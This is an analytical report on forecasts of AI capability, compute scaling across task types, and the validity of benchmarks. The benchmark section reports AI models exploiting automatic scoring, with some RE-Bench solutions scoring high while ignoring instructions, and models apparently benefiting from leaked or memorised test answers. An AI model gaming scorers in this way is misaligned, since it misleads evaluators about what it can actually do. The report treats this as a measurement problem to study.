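Faulty questions may explain some of the shortfall. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, it found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a score much above 84% might have required a model to have seen the answers. If so, 81% was close to the saturation that Epoch AI had predicted. FrontierMath also had many faulty questions, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 40% and 75%.

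On agency, the essay said that "another two years of progress is probably not going to bring them within reach". The deadline is ambiguous because Epoch AI measured progress partly in compute. It estimated that the tenfold increase in training compute then under way was worth about 17 months of better algorithms, so 2025 alone would bring more than two years' worth of progress. The forecast runs to the end of 2025 if it meant progress measured this way, or to early 2027 if it meant calendar years.

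Epoch AI's predictions held up fairly well through the end of 2025. It had said that AI would not yet be able to write a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, for a language as complex as Rust. By February 2026, agents had written one for C, a simpler language. Epoch AI had also expected agents to struggle with Pokémon games "for some time to come", but by July OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*.

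The forecast looks bad at the later date. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and described an experiment in which an engineer asked the model to design an operating system from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with a login screen, windows, and drivers for the disk and keyboard. This is a developer's account of one success, with no success rate. But in early 2025, Epoch AI did not expect agents to do anything close to this for at least the rest of that year. Because the essay never defined "within reach", nobody can say exactly when the forecast failed.

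### The "Bear Case", claim by claim

*A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, was more pessimistic about AI's prospects. He expected that no known method would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and he made separate predictions for each method.

Ruthenis expected pretraining to bring "meaningless benchmark jumps, but nothing paradigm-shifting" with each new model up to GPT-6. ARC Prize, which had been sceptical of scaling, called GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Ruthenis was wrong if we go by product names, but he was writing about models with 1,000 or 10,000 times the pretraining, and OpenAI has also improved its models by other means. We therefore can't tell from Astra's scores what pretraining alone would have achieved.

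He also predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", and that models would fail outside the environments they had trained in. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the second prediction, since its games are unfamiliar and have no instructions. It barely tests the first, because a program can check whether a player has finished a game.

His claim about agency has fared worst. He thought language models were "as terrible at this as they'd been in the GPT-3.5 age". Software agents broke down once a codebase grew complex, he said, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops. He granted that the models could fool people for longer, but thought this scaled badly. An agent that builds a working operating system, even a bad one, has passed the point where he said agents break down.

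Ruthenis was too optimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 because "it's not that difficult", though he allowed that it might take years. AI did not beat it until the following September. He also said that his other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics outright. AI has since proved some open results, but it has not solved mathematics.

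Two of his claims have held up better. He warned that AI breakthroughs would look solid at first and turn out to be mostly hype. Astra's launch was a mild example. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score and revised five published metrics after the launch. The remaining 62.7% is still far above any score from the spring. He also thought claims of tenfold gains in programmers' productivity were greatly overstated. *Anthropic шокираше*, from the Macedonian news site Denar.mk, reports that by November 2026 METR had estimated, with many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models roughly doubled the company's pace of AI progress. That is far less than a tenfold gain, though pace of progress isn't the same as programmers' output.

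His remaining predictions, such as that language models in the 2030s will be useful tools but not autonomous workers, cannot be scored yet.

### Underestimating a known trend

Ruthenis doubted that agents were improving much. Ajeya Cotra accepted that they were and based her forecast on METR's measurements, but still guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, when the best available model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, her median forecast for the longest horizon any model would have by the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. After fixing a bug in early March, it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts "already feel much too conservative", and raised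 her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

She traced the mistake to having mostly extrapolated the average pace since 2019, with a small upward adjustment. Extrapolating the pace since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone about 54. She concluded that the most recent year's pace would have been a better guide than the seven-year average.

That is useful evidence for the steady-gains view, since an informed forecaster assumed steady progress and actual progress was faster. But the evidence is about software tasks, and METR had few long ones left. Only 19 tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had estimated, not measured, the human time for 14 of them. Cotra doubted that METR could build enough harder tasks to test her new guess.

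### Did anyone say these tasks would need a lot of compute?

Wrong predictions count against the low-hanging-fruit view only if they were about compute, and most were not. Hofstadter thought chess required general intelligence, but that is not an estimate of how many calculations a narrow chess program would need. Ruthenis mainly argued that the methods were wrong. In March 2026, a preview of ARC Prize's website stated that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence". Astra's score doesn't refute that unless we know how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new ideas.

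Observers were right that ten thousand times more scale had barely raised the best score on the first ARC puzzles. But that trend was for pretraining, and the breakthrough came from reasoning models, so extrapolating it would have wrongly suggested that the puzzles needed an impossible amount of compute. A flat trend for one method is weak evidence of how much compute the next one will need.

Cost per puzzle depends on the method as well as the puzzle. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. They put this on a par with the top three competition entries of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, though the score is low and those entries faced a different, private set of puzzles.

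Epoch AI's essay came closest to the claim this report examines. It argued that a given amount of progress, whether from compute or better algorithms, would improve agency less than reasoning. It was roughly right about the order, as models reached olympiad gold months before they could build large programs, but it overestimated the gap. By 2026 agency was improving fast, and faster than Cotra had forecast.

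A supporter of the low-hanging-fruit view can accept all of this. When AI solves a task that someone called hard, we learn only that the task needed no more effective compute than was available by then. That amount may still have been large, because developers kept multiplying their compute in the meantime. Surprising successes could keep coming at a steady rate even if each tenfold increase in compute brought fewer of them. Settling this requires an estimate of the compute behind each success, which none of the predictions include.

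### Do people redraw the list after each success?

Critics of AI sceptics often complain that sceptics raise the standard once AI meets it. ARC Prize does this openly because it aims to measure the remaining gap between people and AI. When models close one gap, it builds a test for another. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, about five months before any model came close to a perfect score, it also said that such a score would not prove AGI.

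People have added new puzzles to the list of what AI lacks, but they listed long work and original research, its hardest items, before AI beat the reasoning tests. Both early-2025 forecasts listed agency while AI was still weak at FrontierMath. In November 2025, ARC Prize's website stated that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". After Astra, the foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement, and Case and Danger describe the fourth ARC set as a test of the former.

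Ruthenis's post had the opposite problem. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he pointed to a list of signs, and the reader replied that this amounted to waiting until AI was already AGI. Another commenter answered that people have often wrongly thought a task required general intelligence, as with chess. If only the arrival of AGI can refute a prediction, no earlier development counts for or against it, and we can't use the prediction to judge whether progress is slowing.

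Past predictions were also wrong in both directions. Forecasters were too pessimistic about the olympiad and agents, and too optimistic about FrontierMath. Developers were too optimistic about driverless cars, which arrived years later than many had promised. Unexpected successes are easier to remember than correct predictions of difficulty, so a list of surprises will make the sceptics look less accurate than they were. The full record supports wide uncertainty about when a given capability will arrive.

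### From reasoning tests to the four missing capabilities

The argument from past surprises is strongest for long tasks. Agents have already improved at them faster than Epoch AI, Ruthenis or Cotra expected. ARC-AGI-3 requires some of the same skills, including exploring, remembering and changing plans, though its games are far shorter and tidier than a project that takes a person several weeks.

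The evidence on reliability is weaker. A benchmark score is an average, so a model can score high and still fail unpredictably. Astra's near-perfect result shows that it can be consistent in games with fixed rules. But it scored 45 points lower when the test software stopped carrying its reasoning from one move to the next, which suggests that its consistency depends heavily on the software around it.

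Success at mathematics is almost no evidence about how well AI can handle objects, as Moravec would have expected. Better evidence comes from general models, which have begun to improve at controlling robots. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor from September scored 27.6%. Alex Albert of Anthropic took this as a sign that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that use more compute eventually beat hand-built ones. Albert gave no date, and the scores come from a simulation rather than a physical robot.

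AI's record on reasoning is least informative about open-ended research. Every FrontierMath problem has a set question and a checkable answer, and every ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal that its designers chose. ARC Prize notes that the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Cotra, who had just concluded that she was underestimating AI, still thought it worse than human researchers at "research judgment" and "creativity", and kept her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 at about 10%.

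## How much compute have different kinds of task needed so far?

None of those predictions included an estimate of compute, but several researchers have tried to measure how much different tasks need. The oldest studies are in one way the easiest to interpret. Until about 2020, developers usually trained a separate model for each task, so the compute used to train a model was also the compute used for its task.

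### Error rates before 2020

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, went through 1,058 papers and analysed five tasks: labelling images, locating the objects in a picture, answering questions about a passage, picking out names in a text, and translating. For each task they compared models' error rates with the compute behind them and fitted a curve of this form:

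compute = constant × (1 / error)^k

The exponent k determines how steeply the compute needed rises as the error falls. If k is 9, halving the error takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much compute.

On this measure, halving the error took about 200 times the compute for question answering, which had an exponent of 7.7, and about 16,000 times for labelling images, which had an exponent of about 14. The other three tasks had exponents of around 50, so halving the error would take about a million billion times the compute.

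These figures depend on how one measures compute. For most tasks, Thompson and colleagues had to multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed and the training time, because few papers gave more detail. For image labelling, they could also count the calculations in a single pass through the network, and that measure gave an exponent of 9 instead of 14.

These results aren't evidence that translation is vastly harder per unit of compute than question answering. The translation score counts overlap with a person's translation, and a perfect translation may use different words, so some of the measured 54% error can never be eliminated. Ignoring that part inflates the exponent, as ignoring the floor under the loss does in a scaling law. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 54 points can't be eliminated. Halving the other 14 would lower the measured error only from 54% to 47%, and a true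 exponent of 10 would look like 50.

Thompson and colleagues also projected the compute needed for further improvements. One curve implied that cutting the error in locating objects from 47% to 30% would take about 10³² FLOP, five million times GPT-4's training run. Another, in which compute rises exponentially, fitted the data about as well but gave 10³⁸ FLOP. The researchers did not expect anyone to use that much compute and concluded that deep learning needed more efficient methods. But because the two curves fit about equally well and their estimates differ a millionfold, we can't learn much from them about compute needs beyond the range already tried.

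Thompson and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect compute to rise steeply as error falls. The error of a statistical estimate falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as much data. A network with more parameters than data points then needs four times as many parameters too. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much compute, an exponent of 4. Real models needed far more than that, which they took as a sign that better methods might exist.

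### One game on larger and larger boards

Comparing translation with image labelling means comparing different data, scores and networks. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) avoided this by using a single task, the board game Hex, and making it harder in equal steps. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, but larger boards are harder to play well.

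Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. The networks then played one another, and the best also played a program known to play perfectly on boards of these sizes. Jones rated them all on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict who will win.

Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, compute rose by a factor of nearly 120,000, while the number of cells rose only ninefold. The compute needed to do better than random play also rose, but more slowly. Jones gives a factor of four per step, though the fitted formula in the same paper implies about two.

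On every board, however, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo, so a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

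Whether Hex is harder per unit of compute on a large board depends on the measure. A large board certainly takes more compute before play starts to improve. After that, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in Elo as on a small board. The fitted formula puts perfect play about 240 Elo above random play on a 3×3 board and about 1,900 above it on a 9×9 board, so ten times the compute covers more than the whole distance on the small board and just over a quarter of it on the large one. Gains therefore slow down as the game gets harder if programs are scored by how close they come to perfect play, but not if they are scored in Elo.

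Results on small boards also predicted results on large ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones added boards. If office work or research had a difficulty setting like board size, we could measure easy versions and extrapolate to hard ones. But in Hex, unlike in real work, a program can practise without limit, the winner is clear as soon as the game ends, and a perfect opponent exists to measure the program against.

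Jones also varied how much the programs searched ahead during a game, which is a form of inference compute. A program with ten times more training compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much search.

### Reinforcement learning against longer thinking

In October 2025, Toby Ord made a similar comparison for reasoning models, using charts that OpenAI had published with o1. They plot its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against two kinds of compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord judged that each axis covered a factor of about 100.

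With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Ord estimates that 10 times the reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy about as much as 3 times the inference compute, and that 10,000 times raises it about as much as 100 times. In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which fits this estimate.

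Ord then extended the exchange rate to pretraining, which grew about a hundredfold between successive GPT generations. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he took such a jump to be worth about 1,000 times the inference compute, and therefore about a million times the reinforcement learning compute. The last figure is sensitive to the inference estimate. By Jones's ratio, a tenfold increase in training compute is worth about 15 times the inference compute, so a hundredfold increase is worth about 225 times. Squaring 225, as Ord's exchange rate implies, gives about 50,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, a twentieth of his figure.

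Until 2025 this inefficiency hardly mattered, because reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute. If it goes from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected other developers to make perhaps one more jump that added little to total training compute. After that, most gains from extra compute would have to come from inference, which uses compute every time someone uses the model.

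Some readers disputed Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled. They pointed out that GPT-4.5, whose modest gains had disappointed people, used only 10 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, so nobody should have expected a leap as large as a hundredfold increase had brought. Others thought developers might find more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning. Scores have since risen a great deal, but outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning went into the newer models, so they can't tell whether Ord's exchange rate still holds.

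Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but its tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold in eight months. Ord could still be right that higher scores will take much more inference compute, but the extra cost of any particular score should not last long.

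Ord's rates are weak evidence about how tasks differ. They come mostly from competition mathematics, where a computer can check every answer, so they may make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is on other tasks. He found that o3 also needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench and GPQA, which would fit his rates if GPT-5 had received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But he inferred that tenfold increase from the same pattern.

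### Raising the budget for each attempt

Evaluators can't see how much compute went into training a model, but they can count the tokens it uses on a task and limit them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran recent models with much larger token limits than usual. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports gains that differed across several kinds of work.

Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. Performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, improved by about 22% with limits of up to five million tokens. About 8% of AISI's computer-security tasks required at least ten million tokens to solve, and some took as many as 50 million. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

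AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. If so, how much capability a unit of compute adds would depend more on whether the task can be verified than on how difficult it is. But a plateau on one health benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad rule, and AISI treats the question as open.

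The token limit also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens a task increased the best models' 80% time horizon on the computer-security tasks from about two hours to about 14. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An evaluator who kept the lower limit would cut off the longest tasks first and might wrongly conclude that progress on long work was slowing.

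AISI also compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a skilled person takes. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own, tokens scaled as human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. An exponent of 1 means that tokens per hour of human work are the same for short and long tasks. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This suggests that an hour-long task takes roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a one-minute task, whereas the fitted exponents imply 18 to 60 times as many.

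Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether time horizons are growing only because developers let models use more compute. It counted a success only if the model cost less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. The time horizon grew about as fast under these caps. Redwood also warned of a selection effect, because models pass few long tasks and those they pass may be mainly the cheap ones.

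### What a fixed score costs

Prices are a rougher stand-in for compute, because they also reflect profit margins and the falling cost of chips. But companies publish them, so researchers can compare far more models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three tests. It estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, using the models that offered the best score for the money.

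The price of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year for GPQA's science questions, twelvefold for AIME-style mathematics and fivefold for the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The software estimate was based on only 13 models, and its uncertainty ranged from a 32-fold fall to a rise in price. The cost of running the highest-scoring model on a test, however, grew between three- and eighteenfold a year. Both trends can occur together because, for example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best available score costs ten times as much as before.

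Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the effect of extra spending on scores at a given date, which is roughly the gain per unit of inference compute for each type of task. Their coefficients make sense only if they refer to a tenfold rise in spending. On that reading, spending ten times as much would raise a model's score from 50% to about 64% on the science questions, 67% on the software bugs and 82% on the mathematics. Higher spending also accounted for about half of the yearly progress on the science questions but less than a fifth on the other two.

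Those gaps may come from the tests rather than the tasks, because AIME may have a steeper score curve than the other two. More expensive models also tend to be larger and better in other ways, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking.

Within GPQA, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest band only 1.7-fold. This is the opposite of what one might expect from a simple version of the low-hanging-fruit view, in which difficult work stays expensive. Models had only just reached the highest scores, so developers may still have had plenty of waste to remove, whereas the low scores were already cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that token prices at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, at different speeds for different tasks.

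Ideally, researchers would know the price of each completed task, because a model with cheaper tokens may need more of them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to calculate this for a broad range of models. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a capability scale and found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found much faster declines, partly because they followed the cheapest models at each score, while Zhu tracked the whole market.

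The price per completed task showed no clear trend. Four of the six estimates showed a rise and two a fall, but all six margins of error included no change. Zhu had only one count of tokens per task for each model, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The paper withdraws its first version's result on this question. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data covered too few of their models to test it.

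Any measure of compute per unit of capability depends on how much better one model is than another, and Zhu found that this can change with the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that tied Zhu's capability scale together showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the distances between them did. Under two of three methods, the yearly price fall that Zhu attributed to better models was only about half as large.

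### The results side by side

| Task type | Study | Measure of compute | Fitted relation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Thompson and colleagues | Chips × speed × training time | Halving the error takes about 200 times the compute | Models differ in method and date |
| Labelling images | Thompson and colleagues | Same | About 16,000 times | About 500 times if one counts calculations instead |
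| Locating objects, picking out names, translating | Thompson and colleagues | Same | About 10¹⁵ times | Some of the error may be impossible to remove |
| Hex | Jones | Training FLOP | Seven times the compute for perfect play with each step in board size | Simple rules and unlimited practice |
| Competition mathematics | Ord | Reinforcement-learning and inference compute | Going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the first or 100 times the second | Charts with no numbers on the compute axis |
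| Software engineering | AISI | Tokens per task | About 25% better with ten times the tokens | A token takes more compute in a larger model |
| Health questions | AISI | Tokens per task | No gain beyond the usual budget | One benchmark |
| Science questions, software bugs, mathematics | Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running the test | Ten times the spending takes 50% to about 64%, 67% and 82% | Few models, and prices include more than compute |
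| Mixed text and coding work | Zhu | Token price × tokens per task | No trend established | One token count per model |

The relations are in different units, so we can't rank the tasks by reading down the table. The table leaves out physical manipulation because robotics researchers have fitted their own scaling laws, and open-ended research because nobody has a score to fit a scaling law to.

### Why the comparison is so hard to make

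Developers have become more secretive about compute. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues already had to leave speech recognition out of their analysis because too few papers reported the compute used. Today the training curves of leading models are usually confidential, and OpenAI's unlabelled chart is among the best evidence available.

Algorithms improve while compute grows, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Thompson and colleagues accounted for time in their image data, they found that three years of better methods helped about as much as ten times the compute. If methods improve faster for mathematics than for office work, mathematics will appear to need less compute even if both would need the same amount with equally good methods. Jones avoided this problem only by using one algorithm throughout.

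Thompson and colleagues could match each model's compute to its task, but a model such as GPT-6 Astra does mathematics, programming and games after a single course of training, so we can't say what share of its pretraining went to each. A developer could divide up the reinforcement learning compute, since it knows which tasks the model was trained on, but an outsider can't. Recent studies therefore concentrate on inference compute, which can be attributed to a particular task. But Jones's results show that more training can replace inference, so a task that needs little compute at inference may have needed a lot in training.

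Scores on different tests also have no common unit, and converting everything to money only partly solves this. METR (2026) treats a score as a curve that rises with spending, for both people and AI, and notes that comparing the two requires measuring both kinds of spending in the same unit, such as dollars. METR expects AI's curve to flatten sooner than a person's on most tasks today. The ratio of AI cost to human cost would then depend on the score we require, and a single figure per task would hide this.

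There is no compute figure for tasks that no model has solved, and the two views disagree most about those tasks. A chart of solved tasks could show a steady amount of compute per hour of human work even if the next task needed a thousand times more.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would apply Jones's design to useful work. Researchers would choose several kinds of task, such as mathematics, long software projects and physical manipulation, and build each in steps of increasing difficulty. These tasks have no board size to vary, so a step could instead be a doubling of the time that skilled people take. The researchers would have to time those people themselves, including on projects that last for weeks.

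They would then train a series of models with the same methods and data mix, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Runs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run's size would together use only about 11% as much compute as the largest. Each model would attempt every task many times, with a rising token limit, until its success rate stopped improving. The repeated attempts would give separate thresholds for succeeding half the time and for succeeding 99 times in 100.

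For each kind of task, the researchers could then calculate how many times more compute one more step of difficulty takes, the equivalent of Jones's factor of seven. If the factor were three for mathematics and 30 for long projects, long projects would be harder per unit of compute by a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of test. If the factors were similar and stayed the same from step to step, that would be the best evidence so far for the steady-gains view. A factor that grew with each step would support the low-hanging-fruit view. Repeating the study with the methods of an earlier year would show whether better algorithms had lowered the factors or only lowered every threshold by the same amount.

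Open-ended research would still be difficult to include. Timing a scientist on a question someone else has set doesn't measure the skill of choosing the question, and specialists would have to judge thousands of attempts by hand. Including the other kinds of task would need no new science. A developer could begin by republishing the chart that came with o1, with numbers on the compute axis and a second curve for a test of long tasks.

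## Are benchmarks made of the tasks AI finds easy?

Most estimates of how AI responds to extra compute come from benchmarks, which are not a random sample of the work people do. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are short, self-contained, cheap to run, and scorable by a computer. The same features make a task suitable for reinforcement learning. If AI improves fastest where developers can train it most easily, and benchmarks draw mostly on the same kinds of tasks, they will overstate how broadly AI has improved, an effect called tractability selection.

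Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer can check 40% of all useful tasks. AI's success rate rises from 20% to 80% on those tasks and from 5% to 10% on the rest. Its success rate across all useful tasks then rises from 11% to 38%. On a benchmark that takes 90% of its questions from the checkable tasks, it rises from about 19% to 73%. The benchmark shows twice the gain, even without cheating or marking errors. The low-hanging-fruit view could therefore be right about most of the work while the benchmark kept rising.

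### Criticism of "general" benchmarks

Before chatbots became popular, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticised their field for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general-purpose AI. They questioned the benchmarks' construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures what its makers think it measures. A top score shows that a system is good at the test, but the claim that it also shows progress towards general ability needs separate evidence.

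Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, gathered evidence for a similar case against language-model benchmarks. Test questions leak into training data, and developers design models to score well on well-known tests. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the public physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. Few test makers have checked whether high scores go with good performance on useful work. In interviews with 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks, most doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

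Fodor also suspects that models reach right answers in a different way than people do. Human experts scored four times as high as non-experts on GPQA's harder questions but only twice as high on the easier ones, while language models did about equally well on both. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, models could submit many slightly different solutions and see a score each time, which people had little time to do. Some of the models' solutions got high automatic scores but failed a manual check because they ignored the instructions. METR also found that software project maintainers would reject some code that passes a benchmark's tests.

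Parts of Fodor's argument are out of date. Most of his evidence concerns GPT-4 or older models. He thought models might do well on FrontierMath through elaborate guessing, since only the final number is graded, but AI has since proved mathematical results that were open, which is hard to do by guessing. His point about relevance to useful work has held up better, and test makers have spent much of the time since trying to address it.

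### Did test makers underestimate AI?

Epoch AI offers a different explanation for why benchmark scores run ahead of economic value, which is that benchmark writers did not expect AI to improve so fast. In 2016, language model researchers tended not to imagine models doing paid work. They wrote simple, cheap questions as stand-ins, and within a few years the questions became too easy for models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that test makers often base difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do.

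If surprise was the main cause, the problem should shrink, because test makers now know that AI can do real work and can write tests of it. The problem will last if the main cause is that such work is expensive to mark. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives an idea of the expense. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do its tasks, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and would require finding someone with the right skills who could spare a month.

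Test makers have produced several benchmarks of real work since 2025, which supports Epoch AI's explanation. But those benchmarks have few tasks or are expensive to mark, and the largest sets of scores still come from questions that a computer can check.

### METR's tasks and real software work

METR's time horizons measure tasks in human working hours, which makes them sound closer to real work than a percentage does. METR itself listed five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

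- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much judgment it requires.
- The model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them.

METR also scored its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" that might come from these differences. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because METR itself says the messier tasks are more like an engineer's job.

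Witkin is right that the headline figures overstate what those models could do in a real workplace, but they don't necessarily overstate how fast models improve. If messiness always reduced a model's time horizon by the same share, the trend on messy tasks would run parallel to the published one, some months behind. The low-hanging-fruit view would gain support only if the gap widened as models improved, and one comparison of two halves of a test can't show that.

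Witkin also objects that many of the tasks have public solutions, which could affect the trend itself. Of the 170 tasks he examined, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 task families that METR used and found public solutions for 11 and public tasks for another 10. Newer models may have memorised more of these answers than older ones, which would make their horizons rise faster than their ability. Witkin shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how much it happened.

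### Tests built from what models get wrong

Some test makers choose questions that AI fails. General-knowledge tests had stopped separating the best models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from 2020, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, and others released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions, in subjects from chemistry to law, that the leading models of the time had failed. Lee reports that the best model scored 13.4% at release, and that Gemini 3.1 scored 44.7% by April 2026. In September, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 reached 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2% with the help of tools.

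This adversarial selection makes models look worse at launch than they are. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. A test maker asks it all of them, throws away the roughly 500 it gets right and publishes the rest, so the model's score on the published test is zero. If someone asks the same model the published questions again the next day, its score rises to about 50% without any progress in AI.

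The same selection that understates ability at launch can overstate how fast models improve afterwards. The effect is smaller in practice than in the example, because real test makers check questions against several models and a later model's gains are mostly genuine. But it is still a reason not to infer a general rate of progress from the steep rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose designers targeted what the systems of the time couldn't do.

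Removing easy tasks also lowers the average score. Hong and colleagues tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do, and they dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That makes sense if the goal is to find out what AI still can't do.

Many benchmarks select tasks in ways that both favor and disfavor AI. FrontierMath's problems can be marked automatically, which suits AI, but they are also extremely difficult. So we can't say in general whether benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is.

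Sampling tasks from occupations avoids some of this bias. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks. Instead, AI had improved gradually across a broad range. This is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond the tasks test makers choose. But the sample contained only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes physical work and much office work.

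### Freelance projects that clients paid for

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* draws on work that people had already sold. Researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, including building plans, product models, animated advertisements and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, and the average price was about $633, with a median of $200.

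The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

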